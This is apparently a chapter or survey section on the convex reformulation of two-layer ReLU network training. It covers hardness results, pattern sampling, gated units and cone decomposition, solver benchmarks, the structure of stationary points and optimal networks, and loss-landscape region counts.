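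Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier (2021) studied a single ReLU unit in *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality*. A hyperplane can divide $n$ points in about $n^d$ ways, and one can train the unit by trying them all. They proved that no algorithm can reduce the exponent to anything that grows more slowly than $d$, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. (This widely believed hypothesis states that solving satisfiability problems with three terms per clause takes exponential time.)

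Their proof turns a graph problem into training data. The vertices of the graph have $k$ colours, and the problem is to find one vertex of each colour, with all the chosen vertices joined to each other. Each colour gets two coordinates, and each vertex becomes a point with label 1 on a circle in its colour's coordinates. The construction places many points with label 0 halfway between any two vertices that cannot both be chosen. If the unit fitted both vertices, its input at the midpoint would be the average of two values near 1, and the error there would be too large. The unit can therefore reach the target error only if the graph problem has a solution.

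Wang and Pilanci (2023) proved hardness for wide networks with weight decay in *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training*. They considered the hinge loss and the max-margin problem, which is to find the smallest weights that give every point an output of the correct sign and of size at least 1. Suppose all the labels are 1. The dual constraint from the previous section limits $z\cdot\max(0,Xu)$ for every $u$ of length 1. When $z$ has no negative entries, the largest value of this expression is

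$$\max_{S}\Bigl\|\sum_{i\in S}z_ix_i\Bigr\|$$

where $S$ is any subset of the data points. This is the distance from the origin to the farthest corner of a zonotope. Finding the subset with the longest sum is a form of Max-Cut, the problem of splitting the vertices of a graph into two groups so that the edges between them have the largest total weight. Wang and Pilanci use the hardness of Max-Cut to show that coming within about 0.6% of the optimal training objective is NP-hard.

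| Result | Width | Weight decay | Dimension | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boob and colleagues | 2, plus a ReLU on the output | No | Grows | Decide whether zero error is possible |
| Froese and colleagues | 1 | No | Grows | Find the lowest error |
| Froese and Hertrich | Limited, below $n$ | No | 2 | Decide whether zero error is possible |
| Wang and Pilanci | At least $m^*$ | Yes | Grows | Come within 0.6% of the optimum |

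Only the last result matches the assumptions of the convex problem, and it doesn't cover the squared loss. It also rules out only polynomial time, so it allows an algorithm whose running time is exponential in the rank but proportional to $n$. Together, the results make some exponential dependence on the rank likely, but they don't show that the exponent $3r$ is necessary.

Wang and Pilanci call a data set orthogonal separable if points with the same label never have a negative inner product and points with different labels never have a positive one. Two units are enough for an optimal network on such data. One is active only on points with label $1$ and the other only on points with label $-1$, so a small convex problem finds the exact optimum.

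### Solving the problem with a sample of patterns

Some optimal solution uses at most $n$ of the $2P$ blocks, so nearly all the variables in a large problem can be zero. Pilanci and Ergen proposed drawing vectors $g$ from a Gaussian distribution, keeping the activation patterns of $Xg$, and solving the convex problem with only those patterns. With $\tilde P$ distinct patterns, the reduced problem has $2d\tilde P$ variables.

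Leaving out a block is the same as setting it to zero, so the smaller problem cannot have a lower optimum than the full one, and its solution still corresponds to a ReLU network. In the example with data $1$ and $-1$ from the previous section, a positive $g$ gives the pattern 10 and a negative $g$ gives 01. The optimum is 1.25 with both patterns, 1.375 with only 10, and 2.375 with only 01. Ten draws of $g$ miss one of the two patterns with probability $1/512$.

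The probability of drawing a pattern is the share of all directions that lie in its cone. For the three data points $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, the cones of 111 and 000 are quarter-planes, so each has probability $1/4$. The other four cones are half as wide, so each has probability $1/8$.

Mishkin and colleagues show that the smaller problem has the same optimal value as the original training problem if the sample contains every activation pattern that the units of an optimal network use, and the network has at least as many units as the smaller problem's solution has nonzero blocks. The proof is short because the optimal network is then a candidate solution to the smaller problem.

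We cannot check this condition in advance, since it refers to the patterns of a network we have not yet found. Checking the answer afterwards is also difficult. The solution is optimal for the full problem if its errors $z$ satisfy the dual constraint in every cone, including those the sample missed. Testing this means maximising $|z\cdot\max(0,Xu)|$ over all $u$ of length 1, which is the hard step in Wang and Pilanci's analysis.

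A practical precaution is to train a network with SGD first and add all the patterns that occur during training to the random sample. The convex solution's objective is then at least as low as the SGD network's. Mishkin and colleagues did this in their experiment on artificial classification data, starting from 100 random patterns.

### How many draws find every pattern

If the sample contains all $P$ patterns, it must contain the optimal ones. Ergen and Pilanci calculate how many draws this takes, using the match between patterns and corners of the data zonotope. Let $\theta$ be the probability of drawing the least likely pattern. After $N$ draws, a given pattern is still missing with probability at most $(1-\theta)^N\le e^{-\theta N}$. Adding this up over all patterns shows that the sample is complete with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if

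$$N\ge\frac{1}{\theta}\log\frac{P}{\varepsilon}$$

The points $(2,2)$, $(3,3)$ and $(1,0)$ give four cones, and the narrowest has an angle of 45 degrees, so $\theta=1/8$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the formula gives 48 draws. Ergen and Pilanci define $\theta$ as a probability but enter it in radians for this example, as $\pi/4$. That value would give eight draws, which miss at least one pattern more than half the time.

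Since $\theta$ is at most $1/P$, the formula requires at least $P\log(P/\varepsilon)$ draws. Two data points in nearly the same direction create a very narrow cone, so $\theta$ can be far below $1/P$. Sampling is an easy way to list the patterns when $P$ is moderate, but it does not make the convex problem smaller.

To reduce the number of patterns, Ergen and Pilanci combine sampling with a low-rank approximation. They replace $X$ by its closest matrix of rank $k$, take the patterns of that matrix, and then fit the network to the original data. If the loss changes by at most $L$ times the change in the outputs, the resulting objective is at most

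$$\left(1+\frac{L\,\sigma_{k+1}}{\beta}\right)^2$$

times the optimum. Here $\sigma_{k+1}$ is the largest singular value that the approximation leaves out, a measure of how much of the data it discards. The time is of order $d^3k^3(n/k)^{3k}$, which is polynomial in $n$ and $d$ for a fixed $k$.

The guarantee is useful only if $\sigma_{k+1}$ is small compared with $\beta$. Ergen and Pilanci tested the method on ten artificial data points with $\beta=0.1$ and all the discarded singular values equal to 1. With $L=1$, the upper bound on the objective is 121 times the optimum. The measured objective was closer to the optimum than the bound was.

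### Gated ReLU units and cone decomposition

The inequalities are the other source of cost. Mishkin and colleagues remove them and obtain

$$\min_{w_i}\;\frac12\Bigl\|\sum_iD_iXw_i-y\Bigr\|^2+\beta\sum_i\|w_i\|$$

One block per pattern is now enough, because $w_i$ can point in any direction. The problem is then an ordinary group lasso, equivalent to training a network of gated ReLU units. Such a unit outputs $w\cdot x$ when $g\cdot x\ge0$ and zero otherwise, where $g$ stays fixed during training. An ordinary ReLU unit uses the same vector both to decide whether it is active and to compute its output.

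The optimum of the gated problem is never higher than that of the ReLU problem with the same patterns. Mishkin and colleagues turn the gated solution into a ReLU network by cone decomposition, which splits each block into a difference $w_i=v-v'$ of two vectors in the $i$-th pattern cone. Since $D_iXv-D_iXv'=D_iXw_i$, two ReLU units with output weights of opposite sign reproduce the gated unit's outputs on the data.

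A decomposition exists whenever the cone has an interior. If $c$ is in the interior of the cone, then $w+tc$ also lies in the cone for large enough $t$, and $w=(w+tc)-tc$. A decomposition can fail to exist for a singular cone, meaning one that lies in a lower-dimensional subspace. For example, a unit that counts as on when its input is zero is on at both $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ exactly when the first coordinate of its weight vector is zero, so the cone of this pattern is a line.

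We can drop singular cones without loss. Mishkin and colleagues prove that each one lies inside a cone of full dimension. A ReLU unit's outputs depend on its weights, not on which of the two cones we assign it to, so we can move the block to the larger cone without changing the fit or the penalty. Random sampling excludes singular cones automatically, because a Gaussian vector lies in one with probability zero.

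Without weight decay, the decomposition therefore gives a gated problem with suitable patterns the same optimum as the full ReLU problem. With weight decay, splitting $w$ into $v$ and $v'$ can raise the penalty, since $\|v\|+\|v'\|\ge\|w\|$. For example, if a cone in the plane has angle $2\varphi$ and $w$ is a unit vector perpendicular to the cone's central axis, the shortest decomposition of $w$ has total length $1/\sin\varphi$.

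| Angle of the cone | Total length after splitting |
|---|---|
| 90° | 1.41 |
| 45° | 2.61 |
| 1° | 115 |

Across data sets, the increase can be arbitrarily large, because the cones can be arbitrarily narrow when there are many data points. Mishkin and colleagues prove that the total length at most doubles if the data points are linearly independent, which requires $n\le d$. In general, it grows by a factor of at most $1+2\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value of some subset of the data. For a suitable set of patterns, the ReLU optimum then exceeds the gated optimum by at most $2\beta\kappa\sum_i\|w_i\|$.

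### A guarantee for random data

Kim and Pilanci (2024) proved in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* that, for random data, a small sample of patterns gives an objective not too far above the optimum. The entries of $X$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers, the ratio $c=n/d$ is fixed and at least 1, and $d$ is large. If the number of sampled patterns is of order $\max(m^*,\log n)$, then with high probability

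$$p^*\le\tilde p\le C\sqrt{\log 2n}\;p^*$$

where $p^*$ is the optimal training objective, $\tilde p$ is the optimum of the sampled convex problem with its cone constraints, and $C$ depends on $c$. Since $m^*$ is at most $n+1$, the sampled problem has polynomial size.

The proof starts with the gated problem and compares its optimum for the sample with its optimum for all $P$ patterns. An upper bound for the sample comes from a particular choice of weights. Let $M$ be the average of $D_iXX^\top D_i$ over $N$ sampled patterns, and set

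$$w_i=\frac1N\,X^\top D_iM^{-1}y$$

The sum of the $D_iXw_i$ is then $MM^{-1}y=y$, so the network fits the labels exactly. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total length of the blocks is at most $\sqrt{y^\top M^{-1}y}$, which is at most $\|y\|$ divided by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of $M$. For Gaussian data, sampling on the order of $\log n$ patterns is enough to keep this eigenvalue above a constant times $d$.

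A lower bound for all the patterns comes from the dual problem, in which any permitted $z$ gives a lower bound on the optimum. Kim and Pilanci choose a multiple of the labels, $z=ty$, with $t$ as large as the constraints allow. Unless the penalty is so strong that the optimal gated weights are all zero, this gives at least

$$\frac{\beta\,\|y\|}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $XX^\top$. For Gaussian data it is at most $2(\sqrt n+\sqrt d)^2$ with high probability. Both bounds are proportional to $\beta\|y\|/\sqrt d$ when $n/d$ is fixed, so sampling raises the gated optimum by at most a constant factor.

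The penalty on lengths is essential here. With a penalty on squared lengths, the optimum falls in proportion to $1/N$ as we add patterns, because spreading the weights over many small blocks reduces the sum of their squared lengths. No small sample could then come within a constant factor of the full problem's optimum.

It remains to restore the cone constraints, and Kim and Pilanci do this with the cone decomposition. They measure how sharp a cone is by the length $\|v\|+\|v'\|$ of the shortest decomposition of a vector $w$ of length 1. Suppose the cone contains a vector $u$ of length at most 1 that satisfies each inequality with some room to spare, so that $u+\epsilon w$ and $u-\epsilon w$ are both in the cone. Then

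$$w=\frac12\Bigl(\frac u\epsilon+w\Bigr)-\frac12\Bigl(\frac u\epsilon-w\Bigr)$$

is a decomposition of total length at most $1+1/\epsilon$. Using a comparison theorem for Gaussian processes, they show that randomly drawn cones contain such a vector for every direction $w$, with $1/\epsilon$ of order $\sqrt{\log n}$. Restoring the constraints therefore multiplies the objective by at most this order, which gives the theorem.

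Kim and Pilanci illustrate the method with $n=300$ and $d=10$. They estimate that the full convex problem has about $30^{10} \approx 6\times10^{14}$ variables, but this leaves out the constants. The exact formula gives about $10^{17}$ patterns and $2\times10^{18}$ variables. With sampled patterns, about 30 units were enough to bring the objective close to the lowest value they found.

The theorem doesn't explain this result. For $n/d=30$, the theorem requires more than 100,000 units and guarantees only an objective within about five million times the optimum. If the labels are $1$ and $-1$, even a network with all weights equal to zero satisfies that bound whenever $\beta$ is above about 0.0001. The theorem's contribution is the slow growth with $n$ when $n/d$ stays fixed.

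If $d$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, the factor grows roughly like $(n/d)^2$, because the cones become narrower. The proof also relies on the data having no preferred directions, whereas real data often form clusters or lie close to a subspace. Kim and Pilanci expect the argument to extend to some other rotationally symmetric distributions. The worst-case hardness results do not conflict with the theorem, since a hard data set can be extremely unlikely under a Gaussian distribution. (Under a further assumption about how few patterns change in training, Kim and Pilanci prove a similar bound for gradient methods.)

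Wang and Pilanci's earlier method covers some non-random data. When points with different labels never have a positive inner product, it solves a convex relaxation of Max-Cut and randomly rounds the solution to get activation patterns. The number of patterns grows with $\log n$, and the objective is within about 25% of the optimum for the hinge loss and the max-margin problem. Their proof constructs a network with gated units, so obtaining an ordinary ReLU network would still require a cone decomposition.

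### Solvers and benchmarks

Mishkin and colleagues wrote two solvers that run on GPUs. R-FISTA solves the gated problem. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the squared loss, then shortens every block by a fixed amount, setting blocks no longer than that amount to zero. With momentum from earlier steps, R-FISTA needs on the order of $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ iterations to reach an error $\epsilon$, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ for simpler subgradient methods. For the ReLU problem, an augmented Lagrangian method replaces the cone constraints with penalties for violating them, then alternates between running R-FISTA and adjusting the penalties.

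Mishkin and colleagues tested the solvers on 73 data sets from the public UCI repository, with six values of $\beta$ each, for a total of 438 problems. They also trained the corresponding non-convex networks with SGD and Adam, and kept the best of these runs over seven step sizes and three random seeds. They counted a method as solving a problem if its objective was at most twice the lowest that any method found, which is a loose standard.

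R-FISTA solved half of the gated problems about 100 times faster than SGD and Adam. The augmented Lagrangian method solved 25% more of the ReLU problems than the best competitor. MOSEK, a commercial interior-point solver, often ran out of memory even with 32 gigabytes, three times as much as the other methods had.

Cone decomposition was less successful as a shortcut. On five small data sets, finding the decomposition with the smallest penalty took 38 to 150 seconds, much longer than solving the ReLU problem directly. An approximate decomposition was about 100 times faster and gave similar test accuracy.

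A lower training objective didn't consistently lead to better predictions. In a comparison of methods for training ReLU networks on 20 UCI data sets, the convex method had the highest median test accuracy, or tied for it, on nine, and Adam did on 11. Adam reached 94.8% on one data set where the convex method reached 87.8%, but only 36.5% on another where the convex method reached 89.9%. The convex method's main advantage was that it had no failures of this kind.

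The experiments on images used only gated ReLU networks. The table gives their test accuracy in per cent.

| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| R-FISTA on the convex problem | 97.6 | 56.4 |
| SGD | 97.2 | 54.3 |
| Adagrad | 97.5 | 54.2 |
| Adam | 98.0 | 50.1 |

Mishkin and colleagues also tried 10, 100 and 1,000 sampled patterns on a small medical data set. The spread of test accuracies over repeated samples changed little with $\beta$, even when they sampled few patterns. Accuracy itself depended on $\beta$, and sparse networks generalised best.

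At about the same time, Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi solved the convex problem with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which keeps separate copies of the variables for the fit and for the constraints and gradually makes the copies agree. Kim and Pilanci give the method's computational complexity as order $d^2m^2$, but note that it requires a very wide network and that its error relative to the optimum is unclear. Mishkin and colleagues report that their solvers can handle larger data sets and more patterns. *Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) presents a separate convex approach with public code.

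In 2024, Feng and colleagues introduced CRONOS, a version of ADMM for GPUs. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) uses it to train a convex two-layer network on top of a pre-trained language model, then fine-tunes the result by solving a convex logistic regression problem. Only the training of the added layers is convex, since the language model itself was trained in the ordinary way.

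## What activation patterns reveal about minima and trained networks

Gradient training of a two-layer ReLU network can end at weights that are not a global minimum. With a rare exception, these weights are still the best possible for the activation patterns that the network's units have on the data, so reaching a lower loss requires a pattern that none of the units has.

### Stationary points as optima of smaller convex problems

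A stationary point is a set of weights at which the gradient of the training objective is zero. ReLU networks need a broader definition because the objective has a kink wherever a unit's input is exactly zero at a data point. A set of weights at a kink is Clarke stationary if some weighted average of the gradients just around it is zero. Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci (2020) note in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that the limit points of SGD are almost surely Clarke stationary.

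Every Clarke stationary point of the training problem with weight decay is provably a global optimum of a smaller convex problem: the group lasso with cone constraints from the earlier sections, restricted to the activation patterns of the network's own units.

The proof is short if no data point lies on a unit's boundary. Let $z=y-f(X)$ be the errors. For a unit with weights $u$, output weight $\alpha$ and pattern matrix $D$, setting the derivatives to zero gives

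$$\beta\alpha=z\cdot\max(0,Xu),\qquad \beta u=\alpha X^\top Dz$$

Taking the inner product of the second equation with $u$ and substituting the first gives $\|u\|=|\alpha|$. The vector $X^\top Dz$ therefore has length $\beta$ and points along $u$, or against it if $\alpha$ is negative. This is the optimality condition for a nonzero block of the group lasso, where the gradient of the error term exactly balances that of the penalty. In a convex problem, a point that satisfies the condition for every available block is a global optimum.

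For the earlier data $1$ and $-1$, with labels 2 and 1 and $\beta=0.5$, training can stop at only four values of the objective, whatever the width. Each value corresponds to a set of patterns: 2.5 with none (all weights zero), 2.375 with 01, 1.375 with 10, and 1.25 with both. A wider network can therefore still stop at the poor local minimum of 2.375, for example if it has three units, all with negative weights. This minimum is 1.125 above the global optimum, which is the gap between the optimal values of the convex problem with only pattern 01 and the full convex problem.

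Ergen and Pilanci therefore compare gradient descent to an active-set method, which solves a large problem by working with a few variables at a time. A pattern enters or leaves the working set when a unit's weight vector crosses the hyperplane of a data point. Only finitely many sets of patterns exist, and each determines the directions of its blocks. *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality* (Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci, 2024) concludes that, across all stationary points, the hidden weight vectors have only finitely many directions.

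### Points on the walls between cones

Wang and colleagues count "exactly zero" as a third state, alongside on and off. Ergen and Pilanci state the theorem with only on/off patterns, and that version has exceptions. For example, suppose the data are $(1,-1)$ and $(0,1)$ with labels 2 and 1, $\beta=0.5$, and the single unit has $u=(\sqrt{1.5},0)$ and $\alpha=\sqrt{1.5}$. The unit's input at the second point is then exactly zero.

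Tilting $u$ upwards turns the unit on at the second point, and tilting it downwards improves the fit at the first. Both changes lower the objective, but the gradients on the two sides average to zero, so these weights are Clarke stationary even though they are not optimal in either adjoining cone. The third state removes this exception by confining $u$ to the wall between the cones. In practice the exception matters little, because a small disturbance pushes the weights off such a ridge.

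The converse of the theorem also fails at walls. Mishkin and Pilanci (2023) describe the stationary points as exactly the optima of the restricted problems in *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks*. An example from Wang and colleagues tests this with the points $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, labels 1, 0 and 0, and $\beta=0.1$.

If 100 is the only available pattern, the best block is $(0.86,-0.86)$, which lies on the wall $u_1+u_2=0$ and has an objective of 0.131. Moving the weights across this wall into the cone of 101 immediately reduces the penalty, so training does not stop there. It can continue to the global minimum at the block $(0.86,-0.79)$, where the objective is 0.129.

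### The set of all optimal networks

Assume that the loss is strictly convex, as the squared loss is. Two optimal solutions of the convex problem must then have the same fitted values $\hat y$, because otherwise their average would have a lower loss and no higher penalty. By a similar argument, if both solutions use a block, the two versions must be parallel. Only the lengths $c_i$ of the blocks can differ. If $a_i$ lists the outputs of block $i$ at length 1, with a minus sign for a negative output weight, the optimal solutions are all the choices with

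$$\sum_i c_ia_i=\hat y,\qquad c_i\ge0$$

where $i$ runs over the blocks that some optimal solution uses. Mishkin and Pilanci show that this set is a polytope, the higher-dimensional version of a polygon. It is a single point exactly when the vectors $a_i$ are linearly independent. The optimal network is then unique, apart from renumbering its units and splitting a unit into parallel copies.

Kim and colleagues give an example with more than one solution. The inputs are $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$, both labels are 1, $\beta=0.1$, and the units have biases, which the weight decay also penalises. Three blocks can be active, and at length 1 their outputs on the data are $(1,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The optimal fit is $(0.95,0.95)$. One unit can produce it with the constant function 0.95, and two units can produce it with

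$$f(x)=0.475\max\Bigl(0,\tfrac{\sqrt3x+1}{2}\Bigr)+0.475\max\Bigl(0,\tfrac{1-\sqrt3x}{2}\Bigr)$$

Both networks have an objective of 0.0975. At $x=0$ the second outputs 0.475, half the first network's output, and at $x=10$ it outputs about 4.35.

With one unit, only the constant function is optimal. With two units, we can split the constant function between them in a continuous family of ways, while the other function gives isolated optimal networks. With three units, we can gradually shrink the constant unit while growing the other two, without changing the fit or the penalty, so all the optimal networks are connected.

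Kim and colleagues prove that the same stages occur in general. In the table, $m^*$ is the smallest number of units in an optimal network, and $M^*$ is the largest number in an optimal network whose units have linearly independent outputs on the data. In the example, $m^*=1$ and $M^*=2$.

| Width | Optimal networks |
|---|---|
| $m^*$ | Finitely many, all isolated |
| $m^*+1$ or more | Some belong to continuous families |
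| $M^*$ | At least one is still isolated |
| $M^*+1$ or more | None is isolated, and each is connected to its own renumberings |
| $\min(m^*+M^*,\,n+1)$ or more | All are connected |

### Paths out of a bad minimum

With enough spare units, any network can also be connected to a global minimum by a path along which the objective never rises. Wang and colleagues proved this for width $n+1+m^*$ or more. The path first shifts all the weight onto at most $n+1$ units, which leaves at least $m^*$ free. Then $m^*$ of the free units grow into an optimal network while the old units shrink. Multiplying the new units' weights by $\sqrt t$ and the old ones' by $\sqrt{1-t}$ makes the outputs and the penalty change linearly with $t$. The objective is then a convex function of $t$ with its minimum at $t=1$, so it cannot rise as $t$ goes from 0 to 1.

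Kim and colleagues lowered the required width to $n+1$. They also cite a result that every local minimum is global at this width, but the network with three negative units is a counterexample, since $n+1=3$. What does exist is an escape path. Merging the three units into one leaves the objective at 2.375. A free unit can then grow with a positive weight, which reduces the objective to 1.25. Gradient descent has no reason to follow the first part of this path, because it is flat. (Wang and colleagues say only that all strict local minima are global, and this one is not strict.)

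### Pruning, and choosing between optimal networks

The proof that $n$ units are enough includes a step that removes surplus units, and Mishkin and Pilanci turn this step into a pruning algorithm. The algorithm stops at a corner of the polytope, when the active units' outputs on the data are linearly independent. They call the resulting network minimal, meaning that no optimal network uses only some of its active units.

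A minimal network need not have the fewest units possible. In Kim and colleagues' example, the two-unit network is minimal because $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ are linearly independent, but a different single unit does equally well. So the width after pruning can depend on the starting network.

Mishkin and Pilanci prune further by removing a unit and adjusting the others by least squares to approximate its lost outputs. On five small classification tasks, this gave better test accuracy than removing units at random or removing those with the smallest weights or gradients. On one task, accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than when removing the units with the smallest weights.

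They also searched the set of optimal networks for ten data sets. All optimal networks for a data set have the same training loss and the same total weight decay, but the test accuracy of the best and worst networks found differed by at least 10 percentage points on eight data sets and at least 20 on four. On one medical data set about horses, the worst network scored 59% and the best 85%.

Choosing the network with the lowest test error usually gave the best results, but this is not possible in real use. Choosing by validation error never gave a higher median accuracy than taking the convex solution with the smallest sum of squares, and it was sometimes much worse. The training objective therefore leaves many solutions open, and the training method determines which one is found.

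Ties like these may be rare. Kim and colleagues conjecture that the data sets with more than one optimal network, not counting renumbered copies, have measure zero. Mishkin and Pilanci prove that a restricted problem with $p$ patterns in $d$ dimensions has a unique solution with probability 1 if the data come from a continuous distribution, every pattern is on at $pd$ points or more (200 for 20 patterns in ten dimensions), and no pattern is a candidate for both signs of output weight.

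### When a wide network finds a simple model

When the convex solution is unique and has few nonzero blocks, an optimal wide network computes the same function as a narrow one. In the three-point example of Wang and colleagues, the only nonzero block is $(0.86,-0.79)$. They trained five-unit networks on this example by gradient descent, in two runs. In both, the hidden weight vectors, multiplied by their output weights, lay on the segment from the origin to this block, so the five units together computed the same function as a single unit.

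*Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks Learn the Simplest Model* gives a guarantee of this kind for any width. The inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, the labels are an exact linear function $Xw$ of them, and the network has an extra linear unit. If there are more than $2d$ data points, the network with the smallest penalty among all those that fit the labels is very likely to be the linear function alone.

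The dual constraints show why this holds for large $n$. Let $\hat w$ be $w$ divided by its length, and choose the dual vector $z=X\hat w/n$. Its inner product with the outputs of the linear unit in direction $\hat w$ is about 1. For a ReLU unit with weights $u$ of length 1, the inner product is about $\tfrac12u\cdot\hat w$, because the unit is active at half of the points. A ReLU unit therefore contributes at most half as much to the fit as the linear unit for the same penalty.

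The threshold $2d$ is also the capacity of a linear classifier in Cover's theorem. With fewer than $2d$ data points, some ReLU unit is probably on at all of them, so it gives the same outputs there as a linear unit. The guarantee applies to the optimal network and does not show that gradient training will find it.

### Most regions have no bad minimum

*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, by Kedar Karhadkar, Michael Murray, Hanna Tseran and Guido Montúfar, instead counts the regions of weight space that contain bad local minima. The loss is the squared error without weight decay. For data in general position, each unit has $P=R_0(n,d)$ activation patterns, where $R_0(n,d)$ is the cell count for central arrangements. A layer of $m$ units therefore has $P^m$ joint patterns, each corresponding to one region.

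Inside a region, the network's outputs on the data are smooth functions of the weights. Let $J$ be the matrix of their derivatives, with one row for each data point, and let $z$ be the vector of residuals. At a stationary point, $J^\top z=0$. If the $n$ rows of $J$ are linearly independent, then $z=0$ and the network fits every label exactly. So if $J$ has rank $n$ throughout a region, there is no bad local minimum in the region's interior.

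The derivative of the output at $x_i$ with respect to the weights of unit $j$ is $\alpha_jx_i$ if the unit is on there and zero otherwise. The rank thus depends on the table of zeros and ones that records which units are on at which points. A random square table of this kind is almost always invertible when it is large. Karhadkar and colleagues use this to show that, for almost all data, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the tables allow bad minima if the width is at least $n/d$ and at least of order $\log(n/(\varepsilon d))$. (They exclude points where an output weight is zero.)

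The theorem counts all $2^{nm}$ conceivable tables, whether or not any weights produce them. If $d\ge n$, every table occurs, so the result applies to the actual regions. With ten units and 100 data points in ten dimensions, only about one table in $10^{175}$ occurs, and the theorem's exceptions could include every table that does. A similar theorem for deeper networks also counts conceivable patterns.

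For data on a line and units with biases, Karhadkar and colleagues can list the regions that actually occur. Each unit has $2n$ patterns, because it switches at most once along the line. With $m\ge2n\ln(n/\varepsilon)$ units, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the regions have bad local minima, including minima on the boundaries between regions. The proof resembles the coupon collector problem, since the table has rank $n$ once the units have enough different patterns. For 100 data points and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this takes 1,843 units. With somewhat more units for each sign of the output weight, most regions also contain networks that fit the data exactly.

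The case between one dimension and $n$ dimensions remains open. In experiments with random Gaussian data and random initial weights, the width needed for full rank grew in proportion to $n$, and more slowly for larger $d$, as the theorem for conceivable patterns would suggest.

### Regions of unequal size

Counting regions treats them all equally, but they can differ greatly in size. For the points $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, a random unit is twice as likely to have the pattern 111 as 101. With ten units, the region where all have the pattern 111 is therefore 1,024 times as likely as the region where all have 101. Narrower cones make the difference even larger, and a small fraction of the regions could fill most of weight space.

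Karhadkar and colleagues respond with bounds on volume, which require the data points to be well separated. Suppose the inputs are numbers between $-1$ and $1$, at least $\varphi$ apart, and the hidden weights and biases are also between $-1$ and $1$. If

$$m\ge\frac4\varphi\ln\frac n\varepsilon$$

then regions of full rank fill at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the volume. For 100 evenly spaced inputs and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this takes 1,824 units, almost the same as for the count. If two of the inputs are only 0.001 apart, the bound rises to about 36,800.

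In higher dimensions, they draw the weights from a Gaussian distribution and measure separation by a number $\gamma$. For every fixed nonzero list of coefficients, one per data point, the coefficients of the points where a random unit is on must have a nonzero sum with probability at least $\gamma$. The derivative matrix then has rank $n$ with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if

$$m\ge\frac8{\gamma^2}\ln\frac d\varepsilon+\frac2\gamma\Bigl(\frac nd+1\Bigr)$$

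If the angle between two points is one degree, a random unit distinguishes them with probability $1/180$, so $\gamma$ is at most $1/180$. For $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is then at least 1.8 million units, so the width is "mild" only for well-separated data.

These bounds answer the objection about volume for randomly chosen weights, such as those at the start of training. They do not show which regions training reaches, because gradient descent moves the weights in directions that depend on the labels and could favour regions that are rare under the initial distribution.

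### Do the initial patterns survive?

If most patterns survive training, we can infer much about where training ends from the initial weights. Kim and Pilanci use this to extend their guarantee for randomly sampled patterns to gradient methods. They assume that the data are Gaussian with a fixed ratio $n/d$, and that less than half of the initial patterns, chosen at random, change before training converges. Under these assumptions, for large enough $d$ and $m$, with high probability any stationary point that training reaches has an objective within a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ of the global minimum, as in the sampled convex problem.

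The proof combines two earlier results. The first is that the stationary point is optimal for the patterns that the trained network uses. The second is the guarantee for the sampled convex problem, which applies because those patterns include more than half of the initial patterns, which are a random sample. Patterns that appear during training can lower the optimum but cannot raise it. The proof does not depend on the path the weights take, so the result covers any gradient method for which the assumption holds.

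In the example with data $1$ and $-1$, the initial activation patterns persist if training starts from small weights with $\alpha=|u|$ and takes small steps. The initial signs of the hidden weights then determine the result. Ten units with random signs are as likely to miss one of the two patterns as ten random draws in the convex problem.

Kim and Pilanci offer two kinds of evidence for the assumption. The first is a lemma from 2018, in which Yuanzhi Li and Yingyu Liang proved that most patterns stay the same for a number of steps inversely proportional to the step size. The lemma applies to networks trained by SGD with the cross-entropy loss on data from a limited number of clusters. Kim and Pilanci use a different loss, and their assumption must hold until convergence, whereas the lemma covers only a limited time.

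The second is a direct measurement by Kim and Pilanci, who trained networks by gradient descent with the squared loss, counted how many patterns changed, and report that the assumption held on both random data and MNIST. The guarantee covers only the random data, though, because MNIST images are not Gaussian. The stable numbers of input-space regions in earlier experiments are not evidence for this assumption, because a network can keep the same number of regions while its units' patterns on the data change.

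The assumption also requires randomness, but training changes patterns in response to the errors, so the patterns that change may not be a random selection. Weight decay can also drive units to exactly zero. A unit with zero weights no longer contributes its initial pattern to the restricted problem, even if it kept that pattern until the end. The guarantee is therefore most plausible for wide networks whose hidden weights change little in direction, and less plausible for networks that end up with only a few active units.

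## Other architectures and recent uses of the convex method

The convex method extends to other networks when fixing the activation patterns makes the outputs on the data linear in the remaining variables. The architecture determines how many patterns there are, and therefore how much computation the method requires.

### Convolutional and sparse units

As we saw when counting cells, the rank of a convolutional filter's data is at most the number of weights in the filter, which is nine for a 3 by 3 filter on greyscale images. Ergen and Pilanci study a network that sums each filter's outputs over all patches of an image. They obtain the same kind of group lasso with cone constraints as before, and each block has nine variables for a filter of this size. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest output over the patches, adds inequalities that compare patches and are also linear in the filter's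 weights.

For a fixed filter size, the solving time is polynomial in the number of images and pixels, but the degree is high. With a 3 by 3 filter, the bound on solving time grows as the 27th power of the number of patches, so doubling the number of images multiplies the bound by about 134 million.

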